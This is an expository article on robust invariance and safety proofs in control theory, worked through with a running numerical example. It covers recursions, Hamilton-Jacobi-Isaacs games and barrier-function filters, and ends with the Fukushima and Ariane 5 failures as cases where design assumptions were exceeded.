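# Robust invariance when disturbances and world dynamics cannot be bounded

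## What an invariant assumes about the world

In control theory and computer science, an invariant is a set of states that a system, once inside, never leaves. Engineers use invariants to prove safety, since a machine that starts inside an invariant containing only safe states will stay safe however long it runs. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) lists vehicle platoons, air traffic management, robotics and power networks among the applications that call for formal proofs of this kind. Programmers use a version of the method that goes back to *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967), which attaches a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and requires every command to lead from a true proposition to a true proposition.

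Robust invariance is the harder case, in which something other than the controller also moves the system, such as wind pushing a drone or passengers shifting about in a boat. A proof of robust invariance has to assume a rule for how the system changes and a set of disturbances it may receive, because neither can be derived from mathematics alone.

### One step that stands for all steps

The state of a system is a list of quantities complete enough that knowing the past would not help predict what the system does next. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport writes in his notes on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that what a program does next depends on its current state, not on its history. An action is whatever the controller chooses at a given step. The transition relation is the assumed rule for which states can follow a given state and action. A safety limit is a boundary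 that the state must not cross.

A very small system is enough to show most of what matters. A quantity x grows by 20% a step unless something corrects it:

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |u| at most 1.2 and a safety limit of |x| at most 5.

Here k counts the steps, u is the correction, and w is whatever else moves x. For a balancing robot, x might be the lean, u the push from the motors, and w the gusts and bumps. For a reactor, x might be the temperature relative to its set point, u the heating or cooling, and w the variation in the feed. For a pegged currency, x might be the gap between the market rate and the official peg, u the central bank's trades, and w everybody else's. Left alone, a deviation of 1 passes the safety limit on the ninth step. The point of no return is 6, where the growth in one step equals the strongest correction available.

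If we ignore w for now and the controller follows the policy u = −0.24x, the next state is 0.96x. Any x between −5 and 5 then moves to a value between −4.8 and 4.8, which is still inside the original interval, so the same calculation applies at every later step. A simulation of a million steps would cover one starting point for that many steps, whereas this calculation covers every starting point in the interval for unlimited time.

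The interval is an inductive invariant: a set of states that contains the start and that no allowed step leaves. *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010), a paper on automatic verification, writes the definition as two implications, for a system with initial condition I, transition relation T and candidate set F:

I ⇒ F, and F ∧ T ⇒ F′,

where F′ is F applied to the next state. In words, the start is inside, and from anywhere inside every allowed step ends inside. By induction, every state that the system can reach is inside too. To prove safety one also needs every state in F to respect the safety limit.

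The test looks only one step ahead, and it starts from every state in the set, including states the system could never reach, so a property can always hold and still fail the test. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a dealer and two players pass tokens. The second player starts without one. A game is either active or inactive, and never changes from one to the other. In an active game the dealer can hand a token to the first player, and in an inactive game the dealer can pick up new tokens at will. In any game the first player can hand a token to the second.

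The claim to prove is that the dealer and both players never all hold tokens at once. It is true but not inductive. In an inactive game where both players hold tokens and the dealer has none, the claim holds, but it fails one step later when the dealer picks up a token. No real game reaches that position, because in an inactive game a first player who has handed over a token cannot get another, but the one-step test includes it anyway. Frenkel and colleagues repair the proof with a smaller set that excludes the position. In this set, either the game is active and the dealer holds no token, or at least one of the players holds none. The set passes the test, and the original claim follows from it.

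Safety limits on physical systems run into the same difficulty once w comes back.

### The disturbance set and the order of the quantifiers

A disturbance is any influence on the next state that the controller does not choose: noise, an error in the model, the behaviour of other agents. The disturbance set, written W, contains the disturbances that the proof allows for. A set S within the safety limit is a robust control invariant set if it meets this condition:

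for every x in S there is a permitted u such that, for every w in W, the next state is in S.

Suppose that W contains every w between −0.5 and 0.5. The whole safe interval, from −5 to 5, now fails. At x = 5 the strongest correction brings the next state down to 4.8, and a disturbance of 0.5 lifts it to 5.3. The interval from −3 to 3 passes. At x = 3 the strongest correction gives 2.4, and the disturbance can take that no further than 2.9. (Finding the largest interval that passes is a calculation of its own.)

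The condition covers a single step, but Saoud and Arcak show that a set satisfies it exactly when some controller can keep the state inside the set forever, from any starting state in the set and against any sequence of disturbances from W. If the condition holds, the earlier induction shows that such a controller exists. Conversely, a controller that keeps the state inside forever must keep it inside on the first step from every state in the set, so the condition holds.

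Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, recall a result of the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. If a controller can keep the state within the limit forever from even one starting point, against every disturbance in W, then the region within the limit contains a robust control invariant set. If the region contains no such set, no controller can do this from any starting point.

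The order of the quantifiers determines what the choice of u can depend on. In the standard order, which Trodden and colleagues adopt, u can depend on x but not on w. If u were chosen before x, a single correction would have to work for every state. With W as above and the interval from −3 to 3, no such correction exists, because x = 3 needs a downward correction of at least 1.1 and x = −3 needs an upward one of at least 1.1. If u were chosen after w, the problem would become too easy, because the controller could hold x at exactly 0 against disturbances of up to 1.1 by setting u = −w.

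A controller without foresight has no robust control invariant set against disturbances of 1.1. Whatever it does, the disturbance can push x to 1.1 or beyond. From 1.1 the state grows to 1.32, the strongest correction subtracts 1.2, and the next disturbance adds 1.1, which leaves x at 1.22. The next step takes x to about 1.36, and x keeps growing past 5. Trodden and colleagues derive a general formula for the size of disturbance beyond which no robust control invariant set exists. For a system like this one, which grows when left alone, that limit is the largest correction divided by the growth factor, or 1.2 / 1.2 = 1.

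Robust control invariance is easily confused with robust positive invariance, a stricter property that concerns one fixed policy. A set is robust positively invariant under a policy if, from any state in the set, every disturbance in W leaves the next state in the set. The interval from −3 to 3 is robust positively invariant under u = −0.4x, because the next state is 0.8x + w, which never exceeds 2.9 in size. It is not under u = −0.2x, because the next state is x + w, and a start at 3 can lead to 3.5. The interval is robust control invariant in both cases, because that definition requires only that a suitable action exist.

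Raković and Mayne (2005), in *Set Robust Control Invariance for Linear Discrete Time Systems*, show how to get from robust control invariance to positive invariance. For each state in the set, they collect all the actions that keep every possible next state inside. Any policy that chooses from these actions makes the set positively invariant. In the example, the allowed actions at x = 3 range only from −1.2 to −1.1, while at x = 0 they include every correction the controller can make. A robust control invariant set therefore leaves a designer considerable freedom, mostly at states well away from the edge. A result about a positively invariant set covers only one policy and has to be proved again if the policy changes.

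### Three ways to be without W

Every result so far takes W as given. Li, Li and Kolmanovsky (2023), in *A Unified Safety Protection and Extension Governor*, explicitly assume that the disturbance always lies in a known set. They add that sensor or actuator faults, or rare disturbances outside the assumed bounds, may violate this assumption in operation. An assumed W can be inadequate in quite different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

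A disturbance may have a limit that nobody knows. There is presumably a strongest gust that the balancing robot will ever meet, but no one has measured it. A designer can guess high, since Saoud and Arcak note that a set robust against a larger disturbance set is also robust against any smaller one inside it. But a designer who expects disturbances of 0.5 and doubles the figure to be safe is left with no invariant set larger than the interval from −1 to 1, and with a slightly higher figure there is no invariant set at all. If the guess is too low, an invariant set exists but the proof does not apply.

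Random disturbances can be impossible to bound even when the designer knows their distribution perfectly. If w follows a normal distribution, every finite W misses some possible values. In the example, a single w above 12.2 pushes x past 5 from any state within the safety limit, whatever permitted correction the policy makes. The chance of such a w is the same at every step and above zero, though tiny if the noise is mild. With independent draws and unlimited time, one will eventually occur. No policy can therefore guarantee that x always stays within the safety limit, and any guarantee has to take some other form.

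*Risk-Aware Stability, Ultimate Boundedness, and Positive Invariance* (2022) defines one such form. It replaces the worst outcome with the average over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, known in finance as conditional value at risk. Because the true distribution may not be known exactly, the average is taken under the least favourable distribution in an ambiguity set, a set of distributions any of which might be the true one. A set is invariant in this sense if, from any start inside it, that average stays on the safe side of the boundary at every later step. For linear systems that shrink towards zero without disturbances, the paper gives a radius large enough for invariance, which depends on the random noise only through its covariance, a measure of its spread. The radius grows without limit as ε goes to zero, so making the average stricter does not recover the absolute guarantee.

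Finally, the rule of change itself may be wrong or incomplete. This is manageable if the error stays within a known margin. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) treats linear systems in which the matrix that carries one state to the next can be any member of a known family and can change arbitrarily at each step, with a disturbance from a known W added. If growth in the example can be anywhere from 10% to 30% a step and disturbances stay within 0.5, the interval from −3 to 3 no longer works. From 3, with 30% growth and the largest disturbance, even the strongest correction leaves the state at 3.2. The interval from −2 to 2 still works, because u = −0.6x shrinks the state to between 0.5 and 0.7 of its size before the disturbance acts, so its size never exceeds 1.9.

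This works because the family is known, so the uncertainty about the rule is one more bounded quantity. The problem is worse when the rule is incomplete. Suppose that each correction takes effect one step late and the designer's model omits the delay. The real state then consists of x and the pending correction, and x alone no longer determines what can happen next. If the system starts at x = 3 with no correction pending, follows the policy u = −0.4x up to the maximum of 1.2, and meets a steady disturbance of 0.5, which is inside W, then x reaches 4.1 on the first step and passes 5 on the seventh.

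W may include model error, but counting the delay as part of it leaves no safe set, because the combined error at the first step is 1.7 and the critical size is 1. The currency peg has a similar problem. Traders watch the central bank and change their trades when its policy changes, so the W needed to prove a policy safe depends on that policy.

If the disturbance w has an unknown limit, measurement could in principle reveal it. If w is normally distributed, it has no limit to find, however much data the designer collects. And if the model of the dynamics is wrong, it can mislead even a designer who has measured w correctly. The question in each case is whether a designer can still guarantee safety forever, or only for a stated time or with a stated probability, and what they must know about the world to guarantee even that.

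## Computing a safe set against the worst allowed disturbance

With disturbances of up to 0.5, the interval from −3 to 3 is a robust control invariant set, but the whole safe interval from −5 to 5 is not. A designer would like the largest invariant set within the safety limit, because it leaves the most starting states safe and the most actions open in each of them. If any such set exists, there is a single largest one, because a union of invariant sets is itself invariant (*Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, 2020). A state in the union belongs to one of the sets, and the action that keeps it in that set also keeps it in the union. The largest set is therefore the union of all the invariant sets within the safety limit.

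Control theorists worked out how to find the safe set in the early 1970s. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) studies how feedback can keep an uncertain system in a specified region despite disturbances. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) examines when a controller can do so forever.

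### Working backwards from the safety limit

The computation starts with C₀, the set of all states within the safety limit. C₁ contains the states in C₀ from which some permitted action keeps the next state in C₀ for every disturbance w in W. Repeating this with C₁ in place of C₀ gives C₂, and so on. C_k contains exactly the states that a controller can keep within the limit for at least k steps, whatever disturbances in W occur.

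The calculation ends when a round removes nothing. Every remaining state then has an action that keeps the next state in the set, so the set is robust control invariant. It is also the largest such set, because the recursion never removes a state that belongs to an invariant set S. S lies in C₀, and an action that keeps the state in S also keeps it in C₀, so all of S remains in C₁ and, by the same argument, in every later set.

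The states outside C_k are those from which the disturbances can force the system over the limit in k steps or fewer, so each round of the recursion adds the states from which this takes one step more.

Bertsekas also shows that if a policy that depends on past states or the time can keep the state in a region forever, so can a policy that depends only on the current state.

In the running example every C_k is an interval centred on 0, so its half-width describes it. W runs from −b to b, where b = 0.5 is the size of the largest disturbance. To be sure of landing between −5 and 5, the controller has to aim between −4.5 and 4.5. Its strongest correction is 1.2, so it can do this if |1.2x| ≤ 5.7, which means |x| ≤ 4.75. The first round therefore cuts the half-width from 5 to 4.75, and the second cuts it to 4.54.

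For a linear system in any number of dimensions, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), Trodden and colleagues write the same round as

C_{k+1} = A⁻¹([C_k ⊖ W] ⊕ (−BU)) ∩ X.

Here X is the region within the safety limit and U is the set of permitted actions. C_k ⊖ W is the set of points that stay inside C_k when any w in W is added. The ⊕ operation then enlarges this set by everything the actions can correct. Applying A⁻¹ gives the states that the dynamics carry into the enlarged set, and the last operation removes any that are over the limit. In the example, the interval shrinks from 5 to 4.5, grows to 5.7, and shrinks to 4.75 when divided by 1.2, and the last operation removes nothing.

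The formula shrinks the set before enlarging it because the controller has to act before it knows w. Reversing the two operations gives the correct formula for a controller that sees w first. In the example, both orders give the same interval as long as C_k is at least as wide as W. Once C_k is narrower than W, shrinking it leaves the empty set, so a controller that acts before knowing w has no safe states left, while one that sees w first still has some.

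### Why the calculation may never finish

With b = 0.5, the largest invariant set is the interval from −3.5 to 3.5, because at x = 3.5 the strongest correction brings the state to 3.0 and the largest disturbance takes it back to 3.5. The computed intervals approach this set, with each round removing a sixth of the remaining excess, but no finite number of rounds reaches it. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) identifies this lack of finite termination as the main difficulty in computing exact largest invariant sets, even for linear systems.

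Stopping the recursion early gives a set that looks almost right but does not guarantee lasting safety. After five rounds the interval extends to 4.10. From its edge, the best action can guarantee only that the next state is within 4.22, which is the interval from the round before. In the worst case the state moves out by one interval at each step, so the guarantee covers only five steps. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) note in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that sets from an unfinished recursion are in general not invariant, and that no policy derived from them can ensure that the system always stays within its limits.

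One way around this is to start with a small set already known to be invariant, such as the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and work outwards, adding in each round the states from which some action is sure to reach the current set. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) contrasts this outward recursion with the inward one. The inward recursion approximates the largest invariant set from outside, and if it stops early the result may not be invariant, which makes it less useful for designing a controller. The outward recursion produces an expanding family of invariant sets. The two compare as follows for b = 0.5.

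| Rounds | Radius working inwards from 5 | Radius working outwards from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.54 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 3.74 | 3.02 |
| 20 | 3.54 | 3.42 |

A designer who stops after ten rounds knows that the largest safe radius lies between 3.02 and 3.74, and can use 3.02 with a full guarantee. However, the outward iteration needs an invariant set to start from. In more complex systems, the outward sets may also converge to something smaller than the largest set. The 2022 paper examines when they reach the largest set and how fast they converge.

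Rungger and Tabuada offer two methods for linear systems. One computes an invariant set inside the largest invariant set. The other approximates the largest set from outside as closely as the designer likes, but lets the state exceed the limit by an arbitrarily small margin. A third approach replaces the infinite set of states with a finite number of cells and runs the recursion on those. The recursion must end, because each round either removes a cell or finishes the calculation. The accuracy of the result depends on how small the cells are.

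A more basic worry is that the intersection of all the sets C_k might not be safe either. Suppose a player names any whole number, a countdown starts from that number, and the player loses when it reaches zero. The player can survive any given number of steps by naming a large enough number, so the opening position belongs to every C_k. But it isn't safe forever, because every countdown ends. Bertsekas constructs a numerical example with this defect and gives a condition that excludes it. The condition holds, for instance, when X and U are closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous, and the disturbance is additive, as in the running example. It also holds when there are only finitely many states and actions, as in any calculation on a digital computer.

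### The largest disturbance that any policy can withstand

For the running example, a little algebra replaces the recursion. An interval of radius r has to satisfy two conditions. First, r ≥ b, because the disturbance can push the state to b even when the controller steers exactly to 0. Second, the strongest correction has to keep a state at the edge from leaving the interval, so 1.2r − 1.2 + b ≤ r, which gives r ≤ (1.2 − b)/0.2.

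If b is 0.2 or less, the second condition allows a radius of 5 or more, so the whole safe interval is invariant. Beyond that, the radius falls by 0.5 for every extra 0.1 of disturbance, to 3.5 at b = 0.5 and 2 at b = 0.8. At b = 1 the two conditions meet and leave only the interval from −1 to 1. Above 1 they contradict each other, so the safe set disappears abruptly instead of shrinking to a point.

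At b = 1.1, the recursion's intervals shrink towards a radius of 0.5. The radius is 1.106 after the eleventh round and 1.005 after the twelfth. The twelfth interval is narrower than W, so the thirteenth is empty. A controller can therefore keep a state near 0 within the limit for twelve steps against every allowed disturbance, but it cannot guarantee thirteen steps from any starting state.

Trodden and colleagues obtain such results without running the recursion. They look at the system's modes, by which they mean combinations of the state variables that the dynamics multiply by a fixed factor λ at each step. For a mode with positive λ, they add up how far the disturbances can push it in k steps and compare the total with the room inside the limit plus everything the corrections can do in the meantime. If the disturbances win, C_k is empty. In the running example this gives

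b > (5 + 1.2(1 + λ + … + λ^(k−2))) / (1 + λ + … + λ^(k−1)), with λ = 1.2.

A disturbance above 2.82 defeats every controller within two steps, one above 1.54 within five, and one above 1.08 within thirteen. The threshold falls towards 1 as the number of steps k grows. These figures are exact in one dimension with symmetric limits. In general the conditions are only sufficient, so a disturbance smaller than the formula gives may also defeat every controller. In the authors' numerical tests, the thresholds were sometimes tight and sometimes conservative.

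The formula for unlimited time depends on whether a mode grows or shrinks when left alone. If it grows, with λ above 1, the critical disturbance is, as before, the reach of the corrections divided by λ, and the safety limit drops out. Moving the limit in the example from 5 to 5,000 would leave the critical size at 1. Against a larger disturbance, a wider limit only delays failure, because the state takes longer to reach it, and gives no permanent guarantee. If the mode shrinks, the critical size is (1 − λ) times the limit plus the reach of the corrections. With λ = 0.8 in place of 1.2, the system in the example could withstand disturbances of 0.2 × 5 + 1.2 = 2.2, and with a limit of 10 it could withstand 3.2.

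(These formulas assume that the controller cannot bring the state back to 0 from the edge in one step. If it can, the critical size is simply the limit itself.)

A system with several modes can tolerate only as much disturbance as its most vulnerable mode, which need not be the fastest-growing one. Trodden and colleagues give an example in which one mode grows by 20% a step and another grows by 50% and changes sign each step. Applying the formula to their reported figures gives a critical disturbance of about 0.53 for the faster mode and about 0.29 for the slower. The slower mode tolerates less because the actuator affects it much less than the disturbances do.

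Engineers can use such numbers to choose an actuator, but the authors also consider a hostile reader who can add false data to a control signal. They suggest an attack in which the disturbance always pushes the state further in the direction it has already strayed. In the running example with b = 1.1, the strongest correction exceeds the disturbance by 0.1. Growth adds more than that at any x beyond 0.5, so the attack works from there. Closer to 0, the correction can overshoot to the other side, so the attacker also needs to know which action the policy will take.

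### The worst-case game in continuous time

Many physical systems have no steps. A drone's position changes continuously, and its dynamics give a rate of change ẋ = f(x, u, w). Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, present the safety problem for such systems as a contest between the controller and the disturbance. It is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent here is a device for finding the worst case, and a controller that survives the best possible opponent survives every less skilful one too. (Real people who react to the controller raise a different problem, because their reactions can change W itself.)

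Scoring the game requires a function l(x) that is positive within the safety limit, zero on it and negative beyond. In the running example, l(x) could be 5 − |x|, the distance left to the limit. The score of a trajectory is the lowest value l takes along it. The controller tries to maximize this score and the opponent tries to minimize it. The safety value V(x) is the score when both play optimally from x. The states where V(x) is zero or more are those from which the controller can keep the system within the limit forever, and they make up the largest robust control invariant set.

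The rules must specify what the controller and the disturbance each know when they act. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also lets the disturbance at each moment depend on the controller's present and past actions, but not its future ones, while the controller does not know the present disturbance. This favours the disturbance, which is prudent in a safety proof. The disturbance can even push the state just across the edge of a closed set by reacting to the current action, so the paper defines robust invariance as the ability to keep the state within any margin of the set, however small.

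For many systems, seeing the other side's move gives no advantage. This holds when actions and disturbances affect the rate of change separately, as when a push from the motors and a gust of wind add up. The value of the game is then the same whichever side moves second, a property called Isaacs' condition after the game theorist Rufus Isaacs. The condition can fail when actions and disturbances interact. For example, if the disturbance could reverse the direction of a correction, whichever side moved second could always win.

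The continuous counterpart of the running example has the rate of change 0.2x + u + w, with the same limits on u and x. The controller can hold the state at r if 0.2r + b is at most 1.2, so the largest safe radius is again (1.2 − b)/0.2, up to the limit of 5. The condition that r be at least b no longer applies, so the critical disturbance rises from 1 to 1.2. It is lower in the stepwise version because each disturbance grows for a full step before the controller can respond. A stepwise controller with foresight would also have a critical disturbance of 1.2, as would one that reacts instantly.

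To compute V, one first plays the game up to a finite time T and writes V(x, t) for its value when the state is x at time t. The value satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality,

0 = min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w (∂V/∂x · f(x, u, w)) }, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Neither term in the expression may be negative, and at least one must be zero. Because the first term cannot be negative, the value never exceeds the present distance to the limit. If the first term is zero, the state is already as close to the limit as it will come. Otherwise the second term must be zero, and the value stays constant along the path that both sides choose, because the worst moment is still ahead. The calculation starts at T and runs backwards in time, as the stepwise recursion does. Where a safe set exists, the value inside it stops depending on t as T becomes large, leaving V(x).

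The solution also gives a policy. In each state, the optimal safe action makes V rise fastest, or fall most slowly, against the worst w. In the example, this action is the full correction towards 0.

### Filters and barrier functions

Engineers usually want a system to do a task as well as stay safe. A safety filter lets another controller do the task and replaces its proposed action only if the system could not be kept safe afterwards. With b = 0.5 and the interval from −3.5 to 3.5, the stepwise system can be kept safe after an action if 1.2x + u lies between −3 and 3. When |x| ≤ 1.5, the filter allows every action. At x = 3 it requires a downward correction of at least 0.6, and at x = 3.5 it allows only the full downward correction of 1.2.

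In continuous time, the state cannot leave the safe set without touching its boundary, so the filter of Fisac and colleagues lets the working controller act freely in the interior and imposes the optimal safe action only at the boundary. They choose the action that raises the safety value most, as a precaution against model errors, though a gentler correction would often be enough. They also show that any set of states whose safety value exceeds a given nonnegative level is invariant, which is useful when the assumed W is partly wrong.

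In Fisac and colleagues' rule, the filter takes over once V is no longer positive. The rule relies on V falling smoothly to zero at the edge of the safe set, which does not happen in the running example. From any x up to 3.5, the full correction overcomes growth and disturbance together, so the state never gets closer to the limit than it was at the start, and V(x) = 5 − |x|. V is therefore still 1.5 at 3.5, but just beyond that point the disturbance eventually pushes the state past the limit, and V is negative. A filter that waited for V to reach zero would act too late, so it has to take over at the edge of the set instead. Choi and colleagues note that the value over unlimited time can be discontinuous in this way, and that the equation for it can have more than one solution. They obtain a continuous, unique value by adding a discount factor to the game and by computing the states that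 a system starting in a given set will inevitably pass through, rather than the states from which it will inevitably fail.

Acting only at the boundary has practical drawbacks as well. The intervention is abrupt, and Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a condition that applies only on a thin surface causes trouble for numerical methods. A control barrier function spreads the condition over the whole set. It is a smooth function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In its robust form it has to satisfy, at every state in the set,

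max_u min_w (∂h/∂x · f(x, u, w)) + γh(x) ≥ 0,

for some constant γ above zero. (More general versions replace γh by another increasing function of h.)

Some action must keep h from falling faster than the rate γh, whatever w occurs. Deep inside the set, h is large and the system may approach the edge quickly. Near the edge it must slow down, and on the edge, where h = 0, it may not move outwards at all. The requirement on the edge is the boundary test for invariance, so a set with a robust barrier function is robust control invariant. Freire and colleagues prove a partial converse. If a closed, bounded set is robust control invariant and a continuous policy keeps the state inside it, then any smooth function that describes the set passes the more general form of the barrier test.

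Take h = 9 − x² for the interval from −3 to 3, with b = 0.5 and γ = 1, in the continuous version of the example. For positive x the test becomes

u ≤ −0.2x − 0.5 + (9 − x²)/(2x).

At x = 1 the right-hand side is 3.3, which no permitted action exceeds. At x = 2 it is 0.35. At x = 2.5 the controller has to push back with at least 0.45, and at x = 3 with at least 1.1. If the working controller outputs no correction, the filter begins to override it at about x = 2.2 and pushes harder closer to the edge. With a larger γ, the filter would intervene later and more sharply.

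The filter solves a small optimisation problem at every instant. It selects the permitted action closest to the proposed one, subject to the barrier condition for every w in W. This would impose infinitely many conditions, but Freire and colleagues show that a single worst-case term can replace them all when the disturbance enters linearly and W is convex. If the permitted actions have linear bounds, the problem is a quadratic program, for which fast solvers exist.

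### What extra state variables cost

Using a barrier function takes little computation, but finding one is hard because it amounts to finding an invariant set. The most general method solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion, which take eight terabytes to store at eight bytes each. A common drone model has twelve variables, for position, orientation and their rates of change, and would need 10²⁴ points. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly, and they use a simple point-mass model for their drone experiment on vertical flight. They mention later techniques that split a large system into loosely coupled parts or solve special cases by formula.

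For linear systems, the sets C_k can be represented exactly instead of on a grid, but in several dimensions they are polytopes, and each round can add faces. A designer can use a simpler shape instead, such as an ellipsoid. Bertsekas shows that if a linear system can be stabilised, and its permitted actions and disturbances form ellipsoids, then some ellipsoidal region is invariant under a linear policy, and a recursive matrix equation gives both the region and the policy. An ellipsoid centred on the origin in twelve dimensions takes only 78 numbers to describe, but it will usually be smaller than the largest safe set. For systems with polynomial dynamics, designers can use sum-of-squares optimisation in a similar way.

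Another option is to avoid computing the large set. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a small invariant set and a simple backup controller that keeps the system in it. While the system runs, a computer predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over from the current state. If the predicted path stays within the limit and ends in the small set, the current state is safe. The safe states found this way can extend well beyond the small set.

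Van Wijk and colleagues surround the predicted path with a tube that contains every path the disturbances could cause, and require the whole tube to be safe. Its width depends on the disturbance bound b and on how sensitive the dynamics are. In the continuous example, with b = 0.5 and a backup policy u = −0.4x, the state shrinks at 20% per unit of time when there is no disturbance. The general-purpose bound ignores the direction of change and treats this shrinkage as possible growth, so the tube's radius reaches 4.3 after five units of time. The true deviation is at most 1.6 at that point and can never exceed 2.5. They recommend sharper bounds for systems whose paths converge, as they do here. Their guarantee still needs a known bound on the disturbance.

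The most flexible methods train a neural network to approximate the safety value or a barrier function. A network needs no grid, so it can handle systems with many variables and complicated dynamics. In a short summary of related work, Freire and colleagues note that these methods have worked in practice on more general systems than the exact methods can handle, but usually lack formal guarantees and accept mild violations.

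A proof needs the barrier inequality to hold at every state of the set, whereas training checks it at a finite number of samples. Choi and colleagues narrow this gap on the theoretical side by proving that any smooth function that satisfies a certain inequality everywhere is a valid barrier function. They train a network to satisfy that inequality, but showing that it does so everywhere remains the obstacle.

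Even a small error in a learned set can matter. If the set in the stepwise example with b = 0.5 extended to 3.6 instead of 3.5, the worst disturbances could drive the system from the set's edge over the limit in fifteen steps. A set that is too small is not always safe either, because a subset of an invariant set need not be invariant. For example, the interval from −0.4 to 0.4 lies well inside the safe set, but a single disturbance of 0.5 can push the system out of the interval.

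## What a proof still says when its assumption is false

A proof of robust invariance shows that the state x stays safe if every disturbance w lies in W and the system follows the assumed transition relation. When a disturbance falls outside W, this result is still true, because it covers only the case where every disturbance lies in W, but it no longer implies anything about what the system will do.

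Suppose a designer has proved that the interval from −3 to 3 is safe for disturbances of up to 0.5 under the policy u = −0.4x, with u capped at 1.2 in magnitude. If the real disturbance is a steady 0.6, the assumption is false, but x climbs from 0 towards 3 and never passes it, so no harm follows. With a steady 0.7, x leaves the interval on the ninth step. The controller is then at its maximum, but x keeps growing and passes the safety limit of 5 on the eighteenth step. A single disturbance of 5.5 takes x from 0 past the limit in one step. The proof is identical in all three cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

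The designer can tell them apart by redoing the calculation with a larger W, which sometimes shows that another policy would work. For example, the interval from −2.5 to 2.5 is still invariant under u = −0.48x against disturbances of 0.7, so a slightly stronger policy would have prevented the failure on the eighteenth step.

A brief violation doesn't necessarily end the guarantee either, because the invariance test depends only on the current state. If a disturbance of 0.9 arrives when x is 1, the next state is 1.7, which is inside the interval, so the proof covers every later step as long as w returns to W and stays there. If the same disturbance arrives when x is 3, the next state is 3.3, which is outside the interval, so the proof no longer applies.

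None of this involves a mistake in the proof. Claiming that the whole safe interval withstands disturbances of 0.5 would be a mistake, and a colleague could refute it in one line. But the controller with the forgotten one-step delay fails even though its proof is correct, because the proof assumes there is no delay and the machine has one. Checking the algebra again, even by computer, will not reveal the difference, so someone has to compare the model with the machine.

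Most engineering safety arguments are less formal than this, but they are also conditional. For example, a sea wall protects a power station if the waves stay below a certain height.

### A wave higher than the design height

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the plant's designers used historical records to choose the largest tsunami they would plan for. After the 1960 Chilean earthquake, one of the largest ever recorded, a tsunami reached 3.1 m above sea level at Onahama Port in the same prefecture, and the designers adopted that height as the maximum flood level. The seawalls that later protected the site allowed for a tsunami of up to 5.5 m.

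On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck off the coast. The seawalls held back the first wave, which reached the plant about 40 minutes later and ran up to 4–5 m. The second wave came about ten minutes after the first, ran up to 14–15 m and flooded the main buildings. A design based on three times the historical figure would still have been about five metres too low.

The plant had several levels of protection, each meant to work if another failed, but the flood disabled the first three together. Only one of the thirteen emergency diesel generators, at Unit 6, kept running, and the other five units lost all alternating current. The designers had provided batteries to last eight hours in such a blackout, but the flood also ruined the battery supply at three units. The fuel melted in the three reactors that had been operating. So the flood also violated a second assumption, that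 the backups would not all fail for the same reason.

The IAEA reports that the earthquake accelerations recorded under Units 1–5 that afternoon were also significantly larger than the designers had estimated, but it found no sign of notable damage to safety equipment. It credits the wide margins that Japanese engineers applied to earthquakes but not to floods. The shaking and the flood exceeded their assumed ranges within an hour of each other, and only the flood was disastrous. The flood affected the units unequally. Unit 3 kept some battery power, and its core cooling lasted about 35 hours into the blackout.

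### A range carried over from an earlier rocket

A range can be correct for one machine and wrong for its successor. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, particularly in the software.

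One function in that software aligned the measuring platform before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into flight so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need this, but its engineers left the function in place to keep the two systems alike.

The function computed a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The programmers had found seven variables whose conversion might overflow, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, reasoning that physics limited their values or that the margin was large. The reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, since no trajectory it flew could bring the value to the limit in the first 40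 seconds, but Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast.

The value overflowed about 37 seconds after the start of main engine ignition, and the computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The Board attributes the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of guarding only against random hardware faults. An identical backup can't protect against a design error as it can against a random fault, because both units share the error.

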